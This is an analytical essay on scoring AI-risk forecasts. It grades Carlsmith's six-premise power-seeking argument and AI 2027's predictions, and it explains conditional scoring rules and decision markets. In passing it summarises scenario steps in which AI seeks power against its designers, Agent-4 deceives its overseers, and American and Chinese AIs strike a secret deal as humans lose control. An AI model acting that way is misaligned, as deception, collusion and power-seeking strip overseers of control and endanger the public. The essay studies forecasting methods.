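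Listing alternatives can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If someone names ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the chance that at least one leads there is 65%. If the right figure for each is 3%, that chance is 26%. Anyone who defends a failed scenario by saying that many other routes lead to the same ending should therefore name them and say how likely each one is.

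### Testing both warnings on one argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 argument seems vulnerable to both problems. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the previous ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
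|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically in the world | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5% |
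| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Multiplying the probabilities protects against the conjunction fallacy. Four of the six premises have better than even odds, so a reader who agreed with them one at a time could easily finish with far more than 5% confidence in the conclusion.

Some of Yudkowsky's warnings apply to Carlsmith's forecast more than others. Carlsmith did use conditional probabilities, but it is hard to imagine the later conditions properly. His 40% for the fifth premise assumes that AI has already done over a trillion dollars of damage. That damage would suggest that the technology is more dangerous than expected, but it would also give governments strong reason to act, so it isn't obvious whether 40% is too high or too low.

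Other routes add a little to the total. Even if safe AI is not much harder to build, someone might carelessly release an unsafe system. If the chance of the trillion-dollar damage in this case is 10% instead of 65%, and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, the total rises from about 5% to 6%.

The premises with middling probabilities affect the total most. If every premise were ten percentage points more likely, with the last one capped at 100%, the total would be almost 13%. If every premise were ten points less likely, it would be under 2%. Few people could justify choosing 65% over 75% for a claim about 2070, so the calculation can't show which of these totals is right. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10% by May 2022. His list is more useful for showing two people which premise they disagree about than for producing a precise total.

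It also shows when one failed step is enough to reject a forecast's conclusion. If nobody can build such AI by 2070, Carlsmith's conclusion is false, because his first premise is broad enough that the conclusion can't be true without it. Scenarios usually have much narrower steps, and their endings can still happen even if several of those steps don't.

### How far a miss should shift confidence

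A miss counts against a forecaster only in comparison with someone who expected it more. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability a rival gave to it. To update, multiply the odds before the outcome by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × (author's probability of the outcome ÷ rival's probability of the outcome)

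Suppose an evaluator thinks the author and a rival are equally likely to have the better picture of events. The author gave a step an 80% chance of happening and the rival gave it 40%, so their chances for failure were 20% and 60%. If the step fails, the odds in favor of the author become 20 to 60, or one to three, and the evaluator's confidence in the author falls from 50% to 25%. If the rival had given the step 70%, the odds would be 20 to 30, and confidence would fall only to 40%.

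| Author's probability | Rival's probability | Confidence in author if the step fails | If it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 80% | 70% | 40% | 53% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 40% | 8% | 70% |

The last row shows the risk of overconfidence. An author who says 95% instead of 80% gains three points if the step happens and loses 17 if it doesn't. In the row above it, both forecasters were equally wrong, so the failed step is no reason to favour either. It may still be a reason to trust both less, or to look for a third forecaster who predicted the failure.

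Forecasters who all missed an outcome may still have been wrong by different amounts. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". Still, the result would favour his forecast by seven to one over that of a researcher who had given it 1%.

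For several steps, the evaluator multiplies the ratios. If the author gave each step 80% and the rival gave it 40%, two successes put the odds at four to one in the author's favor, and a failure on a third step reduces them to four to three, or a 57% probability. Each probability has to take earlier outcomes into account, which also prevents the same miss from being counted twice. For example, if the AI propaganda in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay never spreads, both he and a rival should lower their probability that political groups will move to separate platforms because of it. Their probabilities will then be close together, so the odds will change very little if those platforms don't appear.

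### The missing Chinese AI push

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026 (in the chapter "China Wakes Up") and begins to nationalise the country's AI research. Companies start sharing what they know, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company. The collective gets almost half of China's computing power for AI, and over 80% of new chips go to a huge development zone at a nuclear power plant. Meanwhile, Chinese spies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's best model.

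In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called this part of the scenario "more of a miss". They noted that they aren't China experts but thought they would probably have heard if the government had consolidated the country's AI projects. Other evidence from that summer also suggests that Chinese companies were still making their own decisions, even though the state was putting money into AI. According to *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), ETO's digest of Chinese technology news, DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan from investors that included the Chinese government, but its founder kept full voting control. Large Chinese companies were also increasingly buying restricted Nvidia chips directly.

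The rest of the chapter did better. Lifland and his co-authors still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. They also thought the scenario's lag of about six months for Chinese models was basically right, since one combined measure of AI ability put the gap at four months and probably understated it. The shortage of advanced chips, which pushes the government to act in the story, was also real. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a Huawei system designed to link up to 8,192 of the company's own chips into one computer. So the scenario was fairly accurate about China's position but wrong about how its government would respond, at least by that date.

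How much later material this affects depends on why each step happens in the story.

| Later step | Did it need the Chinese push? | Another way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| AI out-codes the best humans (March 2027) | No. It comes from OpenBrain's own research | Not needed |
| China steals Agent-2 (February 2027) | Partly. The push makes theft more urgent | Spies already inside OpenBrain act without a national AI project |
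| American cyberattacks on DeepCent fail (February 2027) | Yes. The new zone's isolated computers protect it | Companies secure their own datacentres |
| DeepCent is two months behind (August 2027) | Mostly. It relies on stolen weights and pooled chips | A Chinese company catches up through its own research |
| Staff catch Agent-4 deceiving them (September 2027) | No. The deception comes from how OpenBrain trained it | Not needed |
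| The committee votes to continue (October 2027) | Partly. The close Chinese rival is the main argument | Officials fear a rival whose progress they can't see, or another American company is close |
| American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal (2029) | Mostly. It needs a powerful Chinese AI | A strong Chinese AI emerges without a national project |

The entry on DeepCent's position is the most important for the plot. By August 2027 in the story, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, OpenBrain alone has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. China's only advantage is centralisation. If Chinese companies don't pool their chips, even a stolen model probably won't keep any of them within two months of OpenBrain.

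Another American company could put OpenBrain under commercial pressure, and the leading American companies are closer together in reality than in the scenario. But an American rival couldn't fully replace DeepCent in the committee's debate, because the White House can restrain an American company. In the slowdown ending, the president shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. He has no such control over a Chinese project, which is why a pause looks so dangerous to the committee.

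The deal between the two AIs matters less than its place late in the race ending suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that people probably last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, more than a year before the deal. By then, OpenBrain's AI has gained the American government's trust. A Chinese counterpart changes who shares power after that, and the arms race helps both AIs obtain factories and weapons, but people could lose control without a Chinese counterpart or an arms race.

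Even where a later step does depend on the Chinese push, the effect of the miss weakens along the chain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the push had a 50% chance of happening, and that a Chinese company would have a 50% chance of being close behind in autumn 2027 with the push and a 20% chance without it. The miss then lowers the chance of a close Chinese rival from 35% to 20%. Suppose also that the committee would have a 60% chance of continuing if it faced a close rival and a 35% chance if it did not. The chance that it continues falls only from 44% to 40%, because the committee could also continue for other reasons.

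A miss can also lower confidence in steps that don't depend on it, if the author relied on the same kind of judgment for both. Lifland and his co-authors said their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, because a survey measure of it had not risen as they expected, although they also wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure. Together with the Chinese miss, this suggests that they overestimated how quickly governments and the public would react. That gives little reason to doubt the forecasts about coding, but it is a reason to be more doubtful about the October 2027 chapter, in which 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem and the White House quickly takes a role in running OpenBrain.

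Events since August support this separation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) used an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, even without the Chinese push. The estimate is rough, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But the speed-up from AI is the central mechanism of *AI 2027*, and most of the plot up to September 2027 depends more on it than on China.

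The miss should lower the authors' credibility, though probably not by much. They never published a probability for the step. A reader who began with even odds between the authors and a rival who gave the step 20% would put the authors at 38% after the miss if they had given it 50%. The figure would be 47% if they had given it 30%, which is plausible for one step in a story they considered only one of many possible futures. Compared with Aschenbrenner, who also expected an all-out Chinese effort, they may have lost no credibility. The story's date for the step might also be early, since Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten has China waking up at around the same time as the American government, in early 2027. A later section covers how to grade a step that comes late.

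### How other forecasters did

A scenario can miss several targets and still be the best forecast anyone made. Other people's forecasts for the same months show what was reasonable to expect at the time.

The closest comparison is the 2025 AI forecasting survey, in which 421 participants predicted test scores and other measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. *AI 2027* has early 2026 forecasts for three of the same tests, RE-Bench, Cybench and OSWorld. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 means matching human experts. Cybench tests hacking.

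| Test | Survey median for end of 2025 | *AI 2027* for early 2026 | Actual at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 62% | 85% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 80% | 73% |

The dates differ by a few months, so the gaps between the last two columns aren't all forecasting errors. On Cybench, the scenario was clearly closer than the survey. Some participants had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. On RE-Bench, the survey median was almost exactly right, though the official result came from testing one model on five of the seven problems, and another model might have scored higher.

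Outside the tests, the typical participant's forecasts were too low on some questions and too high on others. The median forecast for AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual total. Participants also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also expected too much public concern, so that miss should count little against it relative to these forecasters.

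However, these rivals were not very independent. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected such machines later did slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. We also can't tell from one year of test scores which group was right about the next ten years. And because the survey had no question about Chinese government policy, we can't tell from it whether other people would have anticipated the miss on China.

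Todd's October 2026 review covers a wider range of forecasters. He finds that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

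Todd also graded his own forecast. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with actual progress 70–90% as fast as in the story. The story underestimated revenue, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

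This is good evidence that Kokotajlo and his co-authors understood the pace of AI better than most people. We can't learn much from it about their grasp of politics, because the comparisons mostly cover test scores and revenue. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so those results do little to show which forecasters were better.

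Sceptics who expected AI to stall have done worse. Lunt expects that AI will still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident, at the end of 2027, and the mathematics results of 2026 have already contradicted that. Lunt also predicts that no Chinese spies will steal model weights and that no government committee will have the power to pause AI. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the technology and still predict the political steps better than *AI 2027*, which is another reason to compare forecasters on each group of claims separately.

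### What would separate the two main views

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations take time to adopt it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

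A failed step in *AI 2027* often shouldn't count as a point for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the two sides don't seem to disagree strongly about the near future. Kapoor and Larsen spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for such disagreements and, to their surprise, found none. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk that November, both sides thought AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. High test scores and failures at simple tasks are therefore poor evidence for either view.

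They did agree that if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. By strong AGI they mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. A few more years without strong AGI would not refute Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, because their median dates at the time of the statement were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

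Earlier signs are harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor think their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. They expect shortages of real-world data and slow feedback from use to limit the process, while the *AI 2027* team expects it to accelerate sharply. A participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Someone would have to define "fairly general" before anyone could use this as a test.

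METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic bears directly on self-improvement, but it doesn't cleanly distinguish between the two sides' views. In their joint statement, they predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up the research as a whole "but not dramatically so", without saying how large a speed-up would be dramatic. They promised in Asterisk to work together on measures that would show sooner which of their two predicted futures is happening.

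One well-chosen question could be more informative than dozens of test scores. Suppose both sides defined a measure of how fast AI improves once AI does most of the research, and the *AI 2027* team gave a 70% chance of passing some threshold while Narayanan and Kapoor gave 10%. For a reader who started out thinking each side equally likely to be right, passing the threshold would raise confidence in the *AI 2027* team to 88%, and missing it would lower that confidence to 25%.

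## Scoring conditional forecasts when only one branch happens

Most steps in a scenario are conditional, and only some of the conditions come true. If AI never does most of the research, for example, nobody can check a forecast of how fast AI improves once it does. An evaluator therefore needs a way to score the forecasts whose conditions came true without giving credit or blame for the rest.

### The called-off bet

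The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated a conditional forecast as a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if China steals a leading American AI model by the end of 2027, there is an 80% chance that a Chinese company will be within two months of the best American one then. The forecaster should then be willing to pay 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a Chinese company is that close. If no theft happens, the forecast is *void*, so the forecaster gets the 80 cents back and the forecast gets no score, however well Chinese companies have done.

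De Finetti had doubts about using bets to find out what people believe. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, explain that he worried bettors would adjust their prices if they could guess which side an opponent wanted to take. He therefore proposed a penalty as well, which needs no opponent. With A for the condition (the theft) and B for the outcome (a close Chinese rival), it is:

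penalty = (outcome of B − stated probability)² if A happens

penalty = 0 if A does not happen

The outcome of B is 1 if B happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower penalty is better. After a theft, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if a Chinese company is close and 0.64 if none is.

This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule where the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on 6 would expect 0.72 points for saying so, but 0.80 for saying 5%.

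To check the conditional penalty, let q be the forecaster's probability for A, p their real probability for B given A, and x the number they state. The penalty they expect is:

q × [p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²] = q × [p(1 − p) + (x − p)²]

The choice of x affects only the last term, which is smallest when x equals p. If the forecaster gives the theft a 50% chance and believes the conditional probability is 80%, they expect a penalty of 0.080 for stating 80%, 0.091 for stating 95% and 0.100 for stating 60%. The argument assumes that the forecaster thinks A is possible, since otherwise every x has the same expected penalty. It also assumes that stating x doesn't change whether A happens, but it can when decision-makers act on forecasts.

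A void forecast gets a penalty of zero, the same as a perfect forecast, so graders should leave void forecasts out of the average. Suppose someone makes ten conditional forecasts, eight are void, and the other two each score 0.36. The average is 0.36 over the two whose conditions came true but only 0.07 over all ten, which would make a poor forecaster look excellent. Including void forecasts would also give forecasters who could choose their own questions a reason to pick conditions that almost never come true.

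A grader can check whether forecasts contradict each other before any outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 70% chance, B given A 80%, and both A and B 40%. The last number should be 56%, the product of the other two. Schervish and his co-authors show that when forecasts contradict each other in this way, some other set of forecasts gets a lower total penalty whatever happens. In this example, 65%, 72% and 47% would get a lower penalty whether both A and B happened, only A happened, or A didn't happen.

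But the test can miss a contradiction if every forecast might be void. Someone could assign probabilities of 90% and 70% to two incompatible consequences of a theft without facing a certain loss, because there might be no theft. *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011) uses a stricter test, limited to cases where at least one condition comes true, which rules out this pair.

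### Scoring a whole tree

For a tree with several steps, the logarithmic score is more convenient. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for someone who was certain of the right outcome, and it becomes more negative the less likely they thought that outcome was. Because a path probability is a product of conditional probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

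ln(path probability) = ln P(first step) + ln P(second step given the first) + …

The sum has one term for each step on the path that events took. The probabilities on other branches don't appear in it.

Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tom, make these predictions about the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| China steals a leading American model (A) | 70% | 40% |
| A Chinese company is close, given a theft (B given A) | 80% | 50% |
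| A Chinese company is close, given no theft (B given not-A) | 30% | 60% |

Ines thinks Chinese companies need stolen models to catch up. Tom thinks they can catch up through their own research, and that a theft would be a sign they were struggling. The date passes without a theft, and a Chinese company has nearly caught up anyway.

Ines: ln 0.3 + ln 0.3 = −2.41

Tom: ln 0.6 + ln 0.6 = −1.02

Tom scores better because he gave this path a probability of 36%, while Ines gave it 9%. The likelihood ratio is four to one in his favour, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of four, or 1.39. Ines's 80% and Tom's 50% were never tested because no theft occurred. She may have been exactly right about what a theft would have done, but only other kinds of evidence could support that.

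The order could easily have been different.

| What happens | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, and a Chinese company is close | −0.58 | −1.61 |
| Theft, and none is close | −1.97 | −1.61 |
| No theft, and a Chinese company is close | −2.41 | −1.02 |
| No theft, and none is close | −1.56 | −1.43 |

A grader who ignored the condition would have reversed the ranking and put Ines first. Over both branches, Ines gave a close Chinese company a 65% chance (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) and Tom gave it 56%. On that question alone, she scores −0.43 and he −0.58. She would have received credit for expecting the right result, even though she expected it to come mainly from a theft that didn't happen.

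The logarithmic score also stays the same whether the grader treats a sequence of events as one step or several. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 40% chance of a theft and, if it happens, a 50% chance that the American government publicly blames China. If both happen, he scores −1.61 whether the grader uses one step at 20% or two steps at 40% and 50%. The quadratic penalty would be 0.64 for one step and 0.61 for two. When graders count hits, as in the invented set of ten claims earlier, splitting a step can change the result much more.

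The drawback of the logarithmic score is that it heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. According to the *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong. Someone who gave 0% to an event that happened would score minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. A scenario author who wants a score for the whole tree should avoid giving any branch a probability of 0%.

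### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus lets users make forecasts like Ines's and Tom's in a format it calls a conditional pair. The condition is the parent question and the outcome is the child question. Users give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. Metaculus (2023) introduced the format with an example about Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Google's owner, Alphabet. The parent question was whether Bing would have at least 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child question was whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Users gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't.

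Only the forecast that matches the parent's outcome gets a score. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value dropped below the line, Metaculus would score the 44% as an ordinary forecast that resolved yes and ignore the 56%. Conditional forecasts can still reveal disagreements that separate forecasts hide. Two people might both give Bing's rise a 50% chance and Alphabet's fall a 50% chance, but one might think the fall has an 80% chance if Bing rises and 20% if it doesn't, while the other thinks Bing makes no difference. Even forecasts that will never be scored can reveal such disagreements, and Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, suggests using them to compare experts' views of very long-run questions.

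Conditional forecasts are a slow way to build a track record, however. Someone who makes 40 forecasts with unrelated conditions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, should expect two scores and has a 13% chance of getting none. Later steps in a scenario have the same problem. In the invented tree for *AI 2027*, the committee votes only 12% of the time, so a forecast of how it will vote has an 88% chance of being void. Waiting for the outcomes can also take years. One of the first conditional pairs on Metaculus was about whether the United States would go to war with China by 2035 if China's economy overtook America's by 2030.

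Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on unlikely branches, because improving a forecast lowers the expected penalty only in proportion to the chance that its condition happens. Suppose a week of research would move a forecast from 60% to a correct 80%. That would lower the expected penalty by 0.04 if the condition were certain, but by only 0.002 if it had a 5% chance. The problem is worse with real money, because money tied up in a bet that is later voided earns nothing. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the prediction market site, asks why anyone would correct a badly priced conditional market on a war by 2030 if half of such bets will be void and a savings account pays 4%.

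The forecasts that do get scored are also an unusual sample. For example, forecasts of what follows a pause in AI development can be scored only if a pause happens, and most pauses might follow a frightening event. Someone who accurately predicted what followed such a pause may have no idea what would follow one that began with an election or a trade dispute.

### Observing a step and bringing it about

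This also makes it risky to use a conditional forecast as advice. The forecast gives the probability of B once we learn that A has happened, written P(B | A). Someone deciding whether to bring A about needs a different number, the probability of B if they did so, which statisticians write as P(B | do(A)).

Disaster might follow a pause because the same danger caused the disaster and produced the alarming evidence that led to the pause. In an invented example, a pause halves the risk whether or not there is alarming evidence.

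| | Alarming evidence appears (20% chance) | It does not (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 5% |
| Risk of disaster with a pause | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster without one | 40% | 4% |

The risk of disaster is about 16% given a pause and about 6% given no pause. Pausing appears to almost triple the risk because 80% of pauses follow alarming evidence, compared with only 5% of cases without a pause. But the risk would be 5.6% if governments committed now to pausing regardless of the evidence, and 11.2% if they committed now to never pausing.

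A forecaster who puts the probability of disaster given a pause at 16% is right and should get a good score, but an official who took that forecast as a reason not to pause would be making a serious mistake. The mistake is to ignore *confounding*, where a third factor, here the alarming evidence, affects both whether there is a pause and whether there is a disaster.

Tom's forecasts could also be misread as causal claims. He put the chance of there being a close Chinese company at 50% if a model is stolen and 60% if not, but he doesn't think that stealing a model would set China back. Metaculus's instructions don't require a causal link in a conditional pair, and a good pair may instead have a single factor that drives both outcomes. Scenario authors usually claim that one step causes the next, so a good score on a conditional forecast only partly supports their scenario.

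### The dispute over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should use conditional bets to make decisions. In *futarchy*, his proposed form of government, voters choose the goals, traders bet on how well each policy would achieve them, and the government adopts the policy with the best price. On a smaller scale, Tesla's board could open two markets on the company's share price, one void unless the board fires Elon Musk and the other void unless he stays. If the price is higher in the first market, the board should consider firing him.

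The case for this is that markets are good at combining what many people know, and that traders lose money if they bet on what they wish were true. One objection is confounding. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) raised it early on, and *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the blogger Dynomight, made it at greater length. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) applies it to Tesla. In the market conditional on Musk leaving, the share price might be low because a falling price would make the board fire him. Having traders bet on the share price six months after a firing next week would reduce this problem. But traders might also have heard a rumour that the board's chair has come to hate Musk and might even harm Tesla to hurt him. A firing would make the rumour more credible, so the price given a firing could be low even if a new chief executive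 would be better for the company.

Hanson proposes letting the market make the decision, or at least letting the decision-makers trade. In his post *Decision Selection Bias*, he accepts that conditional prices can mislead, but argues that this happens only when a decision rests on information that the prices don't include. He also considers the problem rare, and shows cases where errors in traders' estimates don't change which option looks better.

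Dynomight replied with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, so coin A is the slightly better choice. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and everyone who bet on the other gets their money back. But if traders expect to learn what kind of coin B is before the market closes, they should pay almost $1 for a contract on it. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, it will get flipped, and they will collect $1. They will get a refund if it always lands tails, because its price will collapse and coin A will get flipped instead.

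Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. The price of coin B soon rose to 90%. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that acting on such a price would be a mistake, but argued that the problem arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. An organisation can avoid this by deciding as soon as it reads the price. By the time Bailey's market closed, everyone knew about coin B and the prices were right.

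Dynomight also suggested a version in which nobody knows whether the truth will come out before or after the decision. If the two orders are equally likely, a fair price for coin B is about 74 cents, so following the market would mean flipping the worse coin whenever the decision came first. Hanson's solution is to hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

The Manifold newsletter calls the coin market an edge case and compares it to gerrymandering, which is a real problem for elections but not a reason to give them up. It also describes a test with a more favorable result. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against a market that chose its moves by price, and the market won 4–3. That is almost no evidence that the market chose well, since a player choosing at random would win a best-of-seven match half the time.

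*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later critique, argues that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem. Its main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. Traders know that a market would approve such a waste only if most of them thought the economy was strong. Approval is therefore evidence of a strong economy, which raises the value of contracts that pay out only after approval, even though the bull itself does harm. Conversely, a rescue package for the economy could fail because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

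This is plausible while traders have private information that the price doesn't reflect, but less so if the price reflects everything they know when the decision is made. The evidence is also thin. The critique cites markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. Unpopular features did even worse than their prices implied, and the critique suggests that traders may have taken the decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who studied the markets, learned from Ford that some of those features had never been shown to customers and that bets on them may have been refunded. The apparent optimism could therefore come from recording void bets as failures.

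The disagreement matters less for AI scenarios, because officials and executives, rather than markets, decide whether to pause, release a model or respond to a theft. They often use secret information, and Hanson wrote in 2013 that markets which only advise can be seriously distorted when decision-makers know things that traders don't. Both sides therefore agree that the price for "disaster given a pause" would be a poor estimate of how a pause would change the chance of disaster.

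### Choosing at random

Besides the problem of confounding, forecasters may have a reason to lie when someone will act on their conditional forecasts. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and two co-authors, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, the forecast for A is void, and the expert earns nothing for improving it. If the expert claims that B is incompetent and pushes B's number below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is rewarded for correcting A's forecast.

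No payment formula can fix this if the manager always hires the developer with the better forecast. Suppose two experts agree about the developer the manager will hire but disagree about the other one. Nothing that happens can distinguish the experts, so no formula can give both a positive reason to report what they believe about the developer who isn't hired. Chen and Kash (2011) prove a general version of this result in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, and Dynomight proves a similar one for markets that refund bets when the price is too low.

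The repair is to give every option some chance. The manager announces the probability of each choice, picks one at random using those probabilities, and divides the score by the probability of the option that came up:

score = ordinary score ÷ probability of choosing that option

If the manager hires B with 95% probability and A with 5%, scores for forecasts about B are multiplied by 1.05 and scores for forecasts about A by 20. The forecast about A has only a 5% chance of being tested, but since 0.05 × 20 = 1, improving it is worth as much to the expert on average as if the manager were certain to hire A. The expert therefore no longer gains by lying about B.

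Random choice also deals with confounding. Once the probabilities are set, the manager rolls a die to choose whom to hire, so hidden facts about the developers can't affect the roll. Over many such decisions, the weighted results show the effect of each choice.

Mixing in a few random decisions is less effective. Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though the estimates for adopted proposals could still be biased. The bronze bull critique calculates that if 5% of decisions were made by coin flip, and traders' bets covered both random and ordinary decisions, the misleading link between approval and a strong economy would shrink by only 5%. Bets have to be either weighted or voided whenever the decision wasn't random.

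*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, proposes voiding the bets 99.9% of the time, when the decision-maker can use the prices freely, and making a random choice the other 0.1%. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.) One reader objected that few traders would do research for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid. The post suggests making the stakes a thousand times larger and buying insurance. By its estimate, a $10 million subsidy that the organiser pays only 0.1% of the time would cost about $10,010.

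Chen and her co-authors show that this drawback can't be avoided entirely. The less likely an option is to be chosen, the more the organiser may have to pay if it is, without limit as the probability approaches zero. The manager must also be willing to hire the worse developer sometimes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, offer an alternative without random choices, in which the manager pays a single expert to recommend an option. With the right payments, the expert does best by naming the option the manager would prefer. But the manager learns only which option to take, so a grader learns much less about whether the expert understood both branches.

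### Why this rarely works for AI development

To test both endings of *AI 2027* in this way, the committee in the story would have to roll a die to decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Members who thought that continuing would kill everyone would have to accept, say, a 5% chance of continuing. Members who feared losing to China would have to accept some chance of a pause. Both groups would probably refuse, and it would be hard to argue that they should agree.

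Many important steps are outside the control of the people asking the question. Nobody can draw lots to decide whether a research method works. Chinese leaders could in principle decide at random whether to steal a model, but they would have no reason to do so to help American forecasters. A reader of *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* similarly pointed out that someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them can't make Apple join the scheme.

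An evaluator can't remove this confounding afterwards by estimating how likely each decision was. Suppose a government pauses AI development and the evaluator estimates that it had a 20% chance of doing so. Counting the forecast five times would give it more weight but leave the confounding in place, because the government's reasons for pausing may also have affected what happened next. Even if the government had chosen at random, one pause would be far too few, because the weights balance out only over many decisions. Until then, a single forecast that counts twenty times can outweigh everything else in a forecaster's record.

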